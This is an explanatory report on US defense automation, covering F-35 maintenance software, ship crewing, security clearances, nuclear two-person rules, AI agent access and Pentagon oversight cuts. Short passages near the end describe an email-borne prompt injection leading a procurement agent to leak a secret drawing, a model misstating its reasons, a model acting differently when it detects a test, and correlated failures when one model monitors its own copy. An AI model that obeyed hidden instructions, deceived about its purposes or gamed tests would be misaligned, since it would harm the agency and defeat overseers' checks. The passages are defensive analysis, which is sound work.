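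After a flight, staff take a memory device from the aircraft and load its maintenance data into a squadron server. The data then pass through a national server to a central one, which Lockheed owns. Many parts also have an electronic record of their history and remaining life. When a mechanic installs such a part, its record must be in ALIS before the system will show the aircraft as complete and ready to fly.

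The Pentagon hoped this would speed up support, improve readiness and cut costs. It also wanted a smaller "logistics footprint," meaning less equipment and fewer people to take to a war. This last goal is closer to the race argument than DLA's reasons for automating purchases are, because a squadron that needs fewer people and less cargo can move sooner.

### Hours lost and people added

For GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), auditors visited five of the ten American F-35 sites. Staff at all five said the ALIS software had become faster over the previous five years. But they did not always trust its data, so they also tracked information by hand that it should have recorded. One site estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, the work of roughly three to five people.

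An Air Force unit gave GAO a much higher estimate. It reported spending the equivalent of more than 45,000 hours a year, or about 22 full-time jobs, on extra tasks and manual workarounds, according to Reuters' *F-35 logistics system to be reinvented and renamed, official says*. This estimate is higher partly because it covers every kind of extra task, while the smaller one covers only tracking. Both estimates come from users who had reason to be annoyed with ALIS, and neither subtracts the time that ALIS saved.

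The staffing figures are firmer evidence. Four of the five sites needed more people to support ALIS than the program had planned, and the fifth was a test site with different needs. One Air Force site had 20 people working full time as "ALIS Expeditors," who followed up on problems and pressed the contractor to fix them. The Air Force relied on about eight contractor employees for each squadron server and had decided this was too few. The Marine Corps had planned to use only military personnel but found it too hard to train and keep specialists, so it also hired contractors.

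ALIS also kept aircraft on the ground. Three sites gave GAO annual figures:

| Period | Hours grounded because of ALIS problems | Share of possible flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018–September 2019, first site | 9,262 | 9% |
| October 2018–September 2019, second site | 16,221 | 2% |
| Fiscal 2018, third site | 3,246 | 0.5% |

If each aircraft could fly on any day of the year, 9% equals about 33 idle days per aircraft, 2% about a week and 0.5% about two days. The first site's figure covers time spent waiting for Lockheed to resolve requests for help, mostly about missing or wrong parts records, so the idle aircraft may have had nothing physically wrong with them.

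The Pentagon bought ALIS to automate record-keeping but had no process for measuring how much the system hurt the fleet as a whole. When a missing record grounded an aircraft, staff classed the cause as a supply or maintenance problem. GAO recommended performance measures for ALIS in 2014, and the Pentagon was still working on them five years later.

### Overruling the computer

Data problems often began before a part reached the squadron. In June 2018, one site received 263 spare parts, 213 of them without the required electronic records. Even if a mechanic installed such a part correctly, ALIS could mark the aircraft unfit to fly.

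Squadron leaders could overrule the system, and staff at one site said that leaders commonly let aircraft fly with more than 20 missing or inaccurate records. This human oversight was useful because the mechanics knew the parts were sound and the leaders had the authority to act on that knowledge. A stricter system that locked aircraft until their records were complete would have grounded more airworthy jets.

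But people who overrule a computer every day may start to ignore its warnings. One site had anywhere from zero to 400 record problems a week. Suppose that in a bad week, one of the 400 warnings points to a part that has worn out. A supervisor who clears every warning without looking would be right 399 times but would miss the worn part. Users told GAO they worried about missing a genuine problem this way, or about overlooking something in the spreadsheets they kept instead.

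One commander generally required mechanics to fix the data before a flight but said that in a war, the squadron would fly without it and accept the risk. Wartime pressure would thus make this commander bypass slow software and rely on the mechanics, whereas the race argument predicts that commanders will bypass slow people.

Better software could have avoided much of this. An AI agent could now search old requests for help, match a part to its record and draft a correction in minutes. In 2020, users at three sites said they needed a way to search other squadrons' requests, because they often waited for the contractor to solve a problem it might already have solved elsewhere. An agent would still need access to those files, and it could not work out how many hours a part had flown if nobody had recorded them.

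### A replacement that took six years

In January 2020, the Pentagon said it would replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). Lockheed would supply the hardware and the government would write the software, which would give the Pentagon more control. The F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the aircraft for the services, wanted ODIN to substantially reduce work for mechanics and administrators, much as ALIS was supposed to.

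Progress since then has been slow:

- In 2021, the program paused its work on the software after a 42% cut in development and testing funds. Lieutenant General Eric Fick, who ran the program, said that "we underestimated the complexity" of moving from one system to the other, according to Air Force Times' *F-35 program office announces a ‘strategic pause’ on new logistics system*.
- Between July 2021 and January 2022, staff installed the first 14 sets of new hardware, on time and within budget.
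- The first software was due at squadrons in 2023 but slipped to 2025, Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025* reported.
- In February 2026, the Navy placed a $47.6 million order with Lockheed to continue the change, with the work due to finish in December.

The new hardware is clearly better. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026), an old server could weigh more than 800 pounds. The new equipment weighs about 140 pounds in all, fits in two cases the size of carry-on luggage and runs the ALIS software about twice as fast. A squadron can take it to a remote base much more easily, but it does not solve the problem of parts arriving without their records.

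The F-35's maintenance software is still partly the old system, ALIS. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) described ALIS as the system that tracks maintenance and ODIN as its replacement. The report's chapter *F-35 Lightning II* advises the program to fix ALIS's known security flaws before moving its software to the new hardware. Otherwise, squadrons could end up with the same flaws on the new, smaller hardware.

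The test office also wants ODIN to record when pilots reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight. Pilots sometimes have to do this, which could be disastrous in combat. ALIS cannot log the resets automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them all afterward, so the official figures make the aircraft look more reliable than it is. Automatic recording would take a small job away from pilots and show engineers more accurately what needs repair.

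In April 2026, 12 years after the first recommendation, the Pentagon showed GAO that it had performance measures for ODIN, including how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks and how the system affects fleet readiness. The measures should make it possible to tell whether ODIN reduces hours of manual work, which nobody could establish reliably for ALIS.

Squadrons quickly brought people back when ALIS failed, because they could assign someone to a spreadsheet the next morning. But the Pentagon did not give up on automation. All three redesign projects that GAO examined in 2020 aimed to improve the software, and none proposed going back to simpler systems with more clerks. The extra staff were a stopgap, but they were needed for years because the replacement was late.

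### Parts, mechanics and aircraft that cannot fly

Even perfect software would not have kept the F-35 ready. Between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2025, the share of time that American F-35s could fly and perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% to 44%, while the fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800. Multiplying fleet size by this rate gives roughly 300 usable aircraft at the start and 350 at the end, an increase of only about 17% from a fleet that grew by nearly 80%. The estimate is rough because the rate covers only aircraft that units hold.

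The program office blamed slow repairs and trouble getting parts. Air Force officials also blamed corrosion and late software, which left new jets unable to perform missions when they arrived. GAO's list of main causes does not include ALIS, but it does include a closely related problem, which is that maintainers used to wait until parts ran out before ordering more, although data that could have predicted the best time to order were available. ALIS was supposed to automate this kind of supply work, but GAO had found its supply functions immature in 2019, as MeriTalk reported.

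*Pentagon can't track millions of F-35 spare parts, watchdog finds* (Peck, 2026) reported in November 2026 that, according to GAO, the department still "struggles to account" for the aircraft's parts. AI could predict demand much better than a maintainer who waits until a part runs out, but its predictions will suffer if nobody knows which parts are in stock elsewhere.

The recovery plan, which began in June 2025, would cost about $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through fiscal 2031, including about $7.3 billion for spare parts and repair materials. It aims for the aircraft to be mission-capable 80% of the time by 2030. The plan includes better forecasting and new maintenance tools, but also more depot capacity and a common staffing standard so that each unit has the right number of people. The program had not provided enough staff and equipment to inspect for corrosion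 and deal with it, and this lack of labor directly kept aircraft on the ground.

A simpler change could save time without adding or removing anyone. The program now carries out several inspections separately and wants to do them together. If three inspections each ground an aircraft for two days, doing them at once could return it to service after two days instead of six, with the inspectors working the same number of hours.

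The plan also aims to rely less on contractors. GAO had earlier recommended that the Pentagon reconsider whether the government or a contractor should be primarily responsible for the F-35's information systems. The depot laws reflect the same concern about dependence on contractors, which here applies to software. A government mechanic who has to ask Lockheed to correct a record does not fully control the repair, even in a government-owned hangar.

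### Small crews on the littoral combat ship

The US Navy tried to save labor at sea with the littoral combat ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters. It planned for a core crew of about 40, while the frigates it was retiring had carried around 200. Automated controls would do much of the monitoring of engines and pumps. Forty sailors could sail the ship but could not also do all the cleaning, greasing and repair, so the Navy gave much of that work to contractors in port.

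This reduced labor but also moved some of it ashore. When a ship operated from Singapore, contractors had to travel there to maintain it. The smaller crew also had few sailors to spare. If three sailors fall ill, a crew of 200 loses 1.5% of its strength, while a crew of 40 loses 7.5%.

The Navy raised the core crew to 50 after early experience at sea. Several ships then broke down within about a year. In January 2016, the crew of the *Fort Worth* damaged the ship's gears in Singapore by running the machinery without enough lubricating oil, and investigators blamed them for not following procedures. More sailors would not necessarily have prevented that mistake, and other breakdowns in the class had mechanical causes.

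Later in 2016, the Navy merged the core crew with the specialists who operated the ship's mission equipment, making a single crew of about 70. Part of the increase came from counting specialists who had already been sailing with the ship, but the merger also allowed more people to share the watches and upkeep. The Navy also began moving some maintenance from contractors back to sailors.

The F-35 squadrons needed extra people to make up for poor software until better software arrived. On the littoral combat ship, the work left undone was largely physical and had to be done far from port, so the larger crew became permanent. Adding sailors to a ship designed for a small crew is also harder than adding clerks to a squadron, because each extra sailor needs a bunk, food and fresh water. The ship's designers fixed much of the space for these before anyone knew how many sailors it would take to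 keep the engines running.

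## Security clearances and nuclear weapons plants

The depot laws limit who may repair weapons, to protect public jobs and government control. Secrecy rules also limit who may do defense work. Nobody may see a classified drawing or test result without a security clearance, which a government grants after investigating the person.

Clearance rules could slow automation or speed it up. A government may want to keep secret work in human hands because investigators know how to check a machinist's past and courts can punish one who sells secrets. But cleared workers are scarce and slow to hire, and a few turn out to be disloyal, so a government may also want to rely on fewer of them.

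### How the government clears a plant

A company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for a clearance and cannot apply on its own, according to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, part of the federal industrial security rules (32 CFR Part 117). For most defense firms, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then decides. The company must be American, have a record of lawful conduct and be free of excessive foreign ownership or influence. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider threat program must all hold clearances.

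The company must also keep enough cleared employees to carry out the security rules, so a firm with none could not do classified work. But the minimum is low, because the eCFR allows one employee to hold more than one of the security posts, depending on the size and complexity of the operation. A plant full of robots could probably comply with a handful of cleared staff.

The job-board guide *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* explains that the employer decides which other workers need access. An engineer who tests missile seekers may need a clearance, but a machinist who cuts brackets from an unclassified drawing does not, so the rules affect only part of arms production.

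Applicants for a security clearance fill in a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and police record. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview people who know the applicant. An official called an adjudicator then weighs the results and decides whether to grant the clearance.

Checks continue after a clearance is granted. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) requires cleared contractor staff to report foreign travel and foreign contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs continuous vetting, which searches criminal, financial and other records for signs of trouble. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs, a job site for cleared workers.

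### Eight months for a Top Secret clearance

ClearanceJobs also published the average times that DCSA reported for industry applicants in the third quarter of fiscal 2026:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| **Total** | **197 days** | **243 days** |

Other official figures are much lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret in the second quarter, but these figures cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest 10% of cases. Government-wide averages also differ from contractor averages because they include a very large number of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026).

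All of these numbers may be unreliable. *What DCSA Actually Does*, another job-board guide, cites a December 2025 GAO review that found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate. The Performance Accountability Council put DCSA's backlog at about 117,000 cases at the end of 2025, down 56% since January of that year, which is too large a fall for errors of that kind to explain.

More than half of the wait comes after the investigators finish. Even if software completed every investigation instantly, a Top Secret clearance would still take 146 days. The decision stage is largely officials reading and weighing files, or files waiting for an official, so AI could shorten it a great deal.

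DCSA has started to use AI in background checks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reports that an official there described having it make "little tiny decisions" and then bringing the result to a human. If this works, a state short of cleared workers can automate the vetting instead of the jobs, which weakens one reason for replacing those workers.

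### What the shortage costs

The United States had 3.7 million cleared people at the end of fiscal 2023, according to *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (2026), but most of them already had jobs. The same guide reports that mid-career staff with a Top Secret clearance and access to sensitive intelligence earned $30,000 to $45,000 more in 2024. The investigation costs much less, at $6,240 for Top Secret and $735 for Secret, according to *NISPOM in 2026* (2026).

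Suppose a plant employs 100 people with Top Secret clearances and loses ten a year. If each replacement waits 243 days for a clearance, about seven people are waiting at any time. The plant can give them unclassified work or do without them. If it also pays each of the 100 an extra $30,000 a year for being cleared, that adds $3 million a year, which it would not pay for a machine that did the same work. The $30,000 figure is probably too high for a shop floor, since it comes from people with intelligence access, but the example shows why an employer might want fewer cleared staff even if there were no rival states.

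Government agencies also wait for clearances. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that CISA, which defends civilian federal networks, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026.

New suppliers face a further delay because both the company and its staff need clearances. According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 company applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. DCSA publishes no typical processing time.

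Pentagon officials cite enemies as a reason to hurry. "They're not going to pause the bombing while we get compliant," said Prescott Paulin, who handles relations with industry for the Pentagon's research office. He made the remark at a panel where officials presented a plan to help startups (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). The Defense Innovation Unit would sponsor chosen startups and hold their clearances for more than a year, so they could learn what the military needs before winning a major contract.

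At the same event, DCSA's chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said a new process had made clearances for such companies five to six times faster. It handles people, buildings and other requirements at the same time instead of one after another, and uses AI to sort cases. The number of days saved is unclear without a published figure for the earlier processing time.

Officials argued that they were in a race and responded by vetting more people sooner. Their plan cuts waiting time but still requires clearances. A government under pressure could also lower its standards, which would keep people in the work but make the vetting less useful.

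Replacing cleared workers with machines can also bring in new people who need vetting. Mesquite's Turkish supplier reportedly had remote access. At a plant that handles classified designs, anyone with such access might be able to steal the designs or spoil the product. Such a plant would have to vet the supplier's technicians or train its own, and a cleared robot technician may be harder to find than a cleared assembler.

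### When a cleared person is disloyal

Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy nuclear engineer with a security clearance, tried to sell a foreign government information about the reactors in Virginia-class submarines. He had smuggled documents past security checkpoints a few pages at a time over several years. The foreign government passed his offer to the FBI, whose agents posed as buyers and arrested him in 2021. A judge sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison.

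The case supports both sides of the argument. Toebbe had passed his investigation, and the checkpoints did not catch him. But he had to work slowly for fear of being noticed, and his punishment gives other engineers a reason not to try the same thing.

Ordinary mistakes are far more common. DCSA recorded 815 security violations by contractors in fiscal 2025, according to k4i's *815 Security Violations, 1,032 Open Vulnerabilities*, an unsigned web page. About 59% were data spills, in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system. The total is roughly one violation for every 1,200 of the 984,000 enrolled workers. Contractors report most violations themselves, so the real number is probably higher.

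Software could prevent some of these mistakes, for example by blocking attempts to attach classified files to ordinary emails. Automation would also leave a state with fewer insiders to worry about, but each would have far more access, so a single theft could be much larger. Toebbe needed years to smuggle out his documents, but an AI agent with access to the same files could copy all of them in minutes if an enemy took control of it.

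### The Human Reliability Program

American nuclear weapons plants have the strictest checks on workers. The Department of Energy owns these plants and contractors run them. Technicians assemble and take apart the weapons at Pantex, in Texas.

A clearance is not enough for this work. eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* (10 CFR Part 712) requires a further certification for anyone who works on nuclear explosives or has access to the plutonium and enriched uranium under the tightest protection. It also applies to people who guard or transport them. Each person must pass these checks:

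| Check | How often |
|---|---|
| Review by the person's supervisor | Every year |
| Medical assessment, with an interview by a psychologist | Every year |
| Standard psychological test | At first certification, then every third year |
| Unannounced drug and alcohol tests | At least once every 12 months |
| Review of the person's security file | Every year |

Workers called for an unannounced test must appear within two hours. Those with nuclear explosive duties may not drink alcohol for eight hours before scheduled work. Anyone on sick leave for five days in a row must see a program doctor or psychologist before returning. Workers must report worrying behavior in certified colleagues, and supervisors look for signs such as debts, deceit, sudden mood changes or trouble dealing with stress.

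The program guards against reliable workers becoming unreliable, since a person who passes every check at 30 can be an alcoholic or deep in debt at 40. A supervisor who reasonably believes that a worker is no longer reliable must immediately remove them from these duties. Officials resolve any doubt against the worker, but the worker has the right to a hearing if the department revokes the certification.

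These rules also encourage managers to rely on fewer certified people. Before adding a new kind of post to the program, a manager must consider whether tighter physical or other controls would make certification unnecessary, and must use them if practicable. A locked cage around a storage area could be enough, and so could a robot that kept people away from the material. The reason for using either would be to reduce the number of people who could do great harm, regardless of what China or Russia was doing.

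The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), issued in May, would have ended the Human Reliability Program rule after five years unless the secretary of energy extended it. Many other rules would have expired after one year. The department said it aimed to cut regulatory costs and force regular reviews.

In a letter posted by the California Attorney General (2026), several state attorneys general objected that the department had not justified skipping the normal rulemaking procedure. The department withdrew the rule on July 9 after receiving adverse comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). An identical proposal is still pending. If the department adopts it, checks on the people who handle nuclear weapons could expire because nobody renewed them in time.

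### Two people at every step

A worker can pass every check and still make a mistake or hide an intention to do harm. The Department of Energy order *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (August 2026) therefore forbids leaving anyone alone with unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. A team of at least two must be in the area unless a double lock or another approved system protects the weapon. Each member must hold the reliability certification, understand the task and be in a position to notice a wrong act and respond.

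The order is stricter when a weapon is in a vulnerable state, such as when its explosive is exposed. Nobody may be alone within about six feet of it. Someone reads each step of the procedure aloud, a worker carries it out, and the team records that it is done before going on. Both team members watch every operation and share responsibility for it.

A second person greatly reduces the risk of both undetected mistakes and sabotage. Suppose a technician makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 operations, and a partner misses one such mistake in ten. Only one operation in 10,000 then has a dangerous mistake that nobody notices. Suppose also that one certified worker in 10,000 would be willing to commit sabotage. If managers pair people at random, the chance that both members of a team are willing is one in 100 million.

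The second figure assumes that the two people decide independently. The rule protects much less against two friends who plan something together, or against an enemy who recruits both. The duty to report colleagues may help, since the conspirators would have to hide their plan from everyone else.

The two-person requirement is an unusually strong form of human oversight because the second technician can stop an act before it does harm, while DLA's reviewers check only afterward. It takes at least twice as much labor as letting one person work alone. The department still kept it in the August order, which replaced a version from 2020, while other parts of the government were pressing for faster use of AI.

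The game between two states helps explain this choice. The cost of failure, *f*, includes an accidental nuclear explosion or the theft of a weapon. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), which sets the aims of the safety system, refers to the "potentially unacceptable consequences" of an accident or unauthorized act. Finishing a warhead a week sooner would rarely be worth a noticeable increase in that risk.

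### Could a robot be the second person?

Robots already handle nuclear material where radiation is a hazard to people. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, robotic equipment does some of the handling on ARIES, a production line that takes apart surplus plutonium weapon cores and turns the metal into an oxide powder. The motive is safety, as in shell-filling plants.

Using a robot on an assembled weapon would be harder. The August order requires specific approval of each tool for each operation. The design must leave the weapon safe if the tool breaks, and a tool that applies energy to the weapon must limit that energy to a known, safe level. Changes to approved equipment also need a safety evaluation before use. These conditions suit a robot arm that repeats a fixed motion, but they would be awkward for an AI system whose developer changes the model every few months, because each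 new version would probably need its own evaluation.

A robot could not be one of the two people under the normal rule because it cannot hold the reliability certification. But after an approved safety evaluation, the order allows "other means" of achieving the aim of close two-person coverage. The order does not mention robots or AI. Cameras that let a second technician watch from another room might qualify, and the department could conceivably approve software that checks for wrong steps.

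Software might be good at this because it could check every movement against the written steps without becoming less attentive during a long procedure. Adding it as a third observer would make the work safer with little loss of oversight, but using it to replace the second person would save labor while leaving the remaining technician as the only human who could object.

Replacing both people with AI would make the calculation above less reliable. Suppose one AI model controls the tools, a second copy of the same model watches it, and a flaw makes the model act dangerously in one operation in 10,000. The second copy is likely to have the same flaw, so the chance that both fail may stay close to one in 10,000 instead of falling to one in 100 million. Two models from different companies would be better, but they could still share weaknesses if the companies trained them on similar data.

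### How an AI agent gets access

Software does not hold a security clearance. The Pentagon controls it mainly by approving the system it runs on and giving it credentials:

1. A senior official reviews the system's security risks and authorizes it to operate.
2. The software receives an identity of its own, usually a digital certificate with a secret key. Pentagon certificate policy calls for a human sponsor, who is responsible for a machine's certificate.
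3. Administrators decide which files and programs that identity may use.
4. The system records what the software does, and administrators can revoke its certificate.

The Pentagon developed this approach for servers and conventional programs, which mostly do the same thing every day. An AI agent can choose its own steps, so it is much harder to predict what it will do from what it is allowed to access.

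Official guidance on AI agents is still incomplete. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) set up a project called Enterprise Agents to write a "playbook" for developing and deploying them quickly and securely. In February, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the government, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). The draft proposes a project to adapt existing identity and access systems to agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, it raises the question of how organizations should identify and control software that can act with little supervision.

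More than 600 formal responses arrived, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which describes a talk on next steps that one of the draft's authors was due to give in November. DLA put agents to work before NIST had finished, although DLA may have had adequate rules of its own.

The main difficulty is deciding how much an agent may see. Security specialists favor "least privilege," giving each user only the access a task requires. Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence agencies, said in August that AI had reversed this. An agent now gets "everything it needs to be operating independently" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Cossa's answer was to start with a common identity system.

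A human buyer who orders parts for one vehicle can open the drawings for that vehicle. An AI agent that buys parts for every vehicle may need all the drawings, and it also reads email from outside vendors. A hidden instruction in one vendor's email might get the agent to send out a secret drawing. An agency could reduce the risk by letting one agent read email and another open drawings, with a person or a simple program controlling what passes between them. This would be slower, so an agency in a hurry might skip it.

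Good records help after something has gone wrong. The Marine Corps Association's *Identity-Centric Warfare* argues that the Pentagon must be able to prove "who acted, with what authority, for what purpose." An AI agent's identity and authority are fairly easy to log, but its purpose is harder because the agent's explanation of a purchase may not be the real reason it chose that vendor.

The Pentagon is also automating requests for system access. The DoW CIO's *Automated Workflow for System Access* (February 2026) announced the end of a decades-old paper form for requesting accounts. The CIO's timetable runs to September 2027. If software approves most routine requests, officials will have fewer chances to ask why a particular person or agent needs an account.

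### What vetting a model could mean

An investigator cannot visit an AI model's former neighbors, but each part of human vetting has a rough counterpart:

| For a person | For an AI model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check past conduct | Examine training records and test results | Engineers often cannot trace a behavior to its cause |
| Check foreign ties | Find out who trained it, on what data, and who can change it | The developer may not know everything in the data |
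| Ask about motives | Question the model and study its internal workings | Its answers may be false, and the methods for studying it are incomplete |
| Continuous vetting | Monitor what it does | It may act faster than people can review |
| Threaten prison | Revoke access or retrain it | This may not deter it |

An agency can test a model more thoroughly than it can test a person. It cannot offer a job applicant 10,000 different bribes to see whether one works, but it can do roughly that with copies of a model, and then give the same test to the next version.

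Even if a model passes all 10,000 tests, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about three in 10,000. A model with a perfect test record could still fail about three times a day if it handled all of DLA's roughly 11,000 daily awards. That failure rate may be acceptable for gaskets, but not for work on a nuclear weapon.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but an enemy will look for situations that nobody tested, and the model may behave differently if it detects a test. People also behave better when they know they are being watched, which is one reason the Human Reliability Program uses unannounced tests. An agency could do the same by slipping fake requests into an agent's ordinary work, though they would have to be realistic enough that the agent couldn't tell them from real ones.

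Punishment has no obvious counterpart for AI models. Fear of prison deters people who have plans for their future, and it is unclear whether revoking a model's certificate would influence it in the same way. The human sponsor can lose a job, and so has a reason to set careful limits and read the logs. But like DLA's contracting officers, sponsors answer for choices they did not make and may not have been able to predict.

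Vetting would also have to cover the engineers at the AI company who can change the model. If an agency replaced 1,000 cleared buyers with copies of one model, a single disloyal engineer could affect every copy. The government might then want to check this small group about as closely as it checks the technicians at Pantex, and to forbid any of them from changing the model without a second person.

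## US cuts to weapons testing and contract oversight since 2025

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing to cut its civilian staff to 30. In November, he announced a wider overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons and said that speed was now its "organizing principle." The Department of Energy, by contrast, kept its two-person rule for nuclear weapons work in 2026 despite the extra labor.

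These cuts look like the race argument in its most direct form, with a government cutting back its own checks because they take time. But their effect depends on what happens to each check after the person who did it leaves. If software takes over, the check has been automated, as happened with much of DLA's routine buying. If nobody takes over, the process gets faster without any AI, and no person or machine looks for faults. So far, the Pentagon seems to have transferred or dropped more of these checks than it has automated.

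### The operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun, which failed its tests. The military services test their own weapons. DOT&E's staff oversee those tests and report to the secretary of defense and Congress on whether the weapons work in realistic combat conditions.

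In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth left the office with 30 civilians, including one senior executive, and 15 military staff. The other civilians were to receive layoff notices within seven days, and contractors had to stop work in the same week. Hegseth wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected how quickly the Pentagon could deploy weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. He did not mention China or AI in the memo.

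Counts of the earlier staff differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians at work. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 positions. Depending on the count, the cut to 30 was between 63% and 76%. The office has since recovered some positions:

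| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The number of positions fell faster than the number of programs, so there are now almost four programs per position instead of three.

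Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO they had been given more programs, some in fields they did not know well. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports particular gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who had roughly the standing of a two-star general when dealing with the services. A junior official may find it harder to tell a general that a test was too easy.

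When the contracts ended, DOT&E's staff also lost access to the Pentagon's raw test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit research center that manages the data, was no longer providing support. A department that was replacing test overseers with AI would have needed those data even more.

DOT&E's oversight is also weakest for the programs that the Pentagon is trying to develop fastest. These programs use the "middle tier of acquisition," a shortened route for developing weapons that skips many of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more of them, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. DOT&E staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires of other programs.

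### The November 2025 reforms and the AI strategy

On November 7, 2025, Hegseth renamed the Pentagon's buying system the Warfighting Acquisition System and put it on a "wartime footing," according to Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025). The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* lays out the plans. Its first aim is to field technology at a rate that "outpaces our adversaries." It also calls for more production and a willingness to accept more risk.

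Hegseth said the Pentagon would deliberately take more risk in buying weapons so that troops would face less in operations, Military Times reported. In terms of the two-state game, he judged that the gain from speed, *g*, was larger than the loss from failures, *f*. That is plausible if the failures are canceled projects and wasted money. But a weapon that reaches troops with a hidden fault shifts risk from the buying process to operations, where Hegseth wanted to reduce it.

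The strategy objects to "bureaucratic test managers," but it also calls for more test ranges, equipment and testers, and says speed must not compromise technical excellence. It returns oversight of testing to the military services for most programs, so people in the service that wants a weapon will more often judge whether the tests were good enough.

It also gives the executives who run groups of related weapons direct authority over testers and engineers. Program leaders will supervise technical experts and rate their performance, and the experts are to help reduce testing. This could settle disputes faster, but if an engineer delays a program to repeat a test, the leader responsible for its schedule may also rate that engineer's performance.

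The January 2026 AI strategy, which set up the Enterprise Agents project, has a broader scope. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Steckler 2026), quotes the strategy's demand for an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back." Taken literally, that includes supply, testing and contract offices. The strategy also calls for "re-inventing" how the military operates, rather than only adding AI to "existing workflows." An office can add AI to its present process without removing any human approvals, but if it redesigns the process, it has to decide which approvals to keep.

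### Contract auditors and plant inspectors

Two other agencies check the companies that make weapons. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) examines what the companies charge. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) inspects their plants and checks whether they deliver what they promised.

Both agencies had begun to shrink before Hegseth took office. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) reports that DCMA's planned staff fell by 2.2% in fiscal 2023, while DCAA's fell by 1.4% that year and 1.9% the next. Hegseth froze civilian hiring in February 2025, a few months before the Pentagon cut the test office, but DCAA obtained exemptions for contract auditors.

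DCAA's results may help explain this. According to Reynolds's summary of its annual report, *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*, the agency issued 2,480 audit reports in fiscal 2025 and saved $5.3 billion, slightly more than the $5.1 billion of the year before. It calculated that each dollar spent on auditing saved $7.50. The agency has an interest in reporting high savings, and its least useful audits surely save less than the average. Still, it is easier to show the money an audit recovered than an accident that test oversight may have prevented.

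The change in DCMA's workforce is less clear. The agency had 9,471 civilian employees in September 2025, and GAO's percentages imply about 10,300 planned positions in fiscal 2023. It may therefore have shrunk by roughly 8%, but the comparison is inexact because one figure counts employees and the other counts planned positions. The September figure could also include people who had accepted an offer to resign and were on paid leave until the end of the month.

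DCMA also took on new duties and reorganized in the same period. It took over the list of drones approved for military use, and in October it replaced the three regional commands that contained 60% of its staff. It will also work with the Pentagon's new Wartime Production Unit to make large contractors increase production. Its inspectors could help because they know the plants well, but the agency will have to press plants to deliver more missiles while also rejecting defective ones.

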